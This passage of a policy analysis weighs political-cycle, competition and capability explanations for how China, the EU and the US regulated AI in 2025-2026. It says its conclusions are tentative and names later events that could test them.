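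China's path has a combination of explanations. Singer and Sheehan's cycle of loosening and tightening predicted stricter rules once leaders felt strong again. That fits the new rules on content and AI companions, since most were under way before Mythos. The warnings about agents and hacking in late 2026 look more like a response to new AI abilities. Competition limited the burden that both kinds of rules placed on companies.

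These judgements are tentative because there are so few cases and several possible causes often changed at once. For example, DeepSeek's success, Trump's return and the Paris summit all came within a few weeks of each other in early 2025, and any of them could have influenced European decisions. The cases also affect each other, since Chinese officials study Western rules and European officials respond to American pressure. Two years is too short to observe a full political cycle, and much of American policy is secret.

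Later events could help distinguish between these explanations. If the next American president keeps the June 2026 order, the political cycle will look like a weaker explanation. If the EU postpones its high-risk duties again in 2027 while Chinese and American developers continue to gain ground, the competition explanation will look stronger. The capability explanation would gain the most support if a Chinese model shocked Beijing as Mythos shocked Washington and the CAC then held back the model's release.
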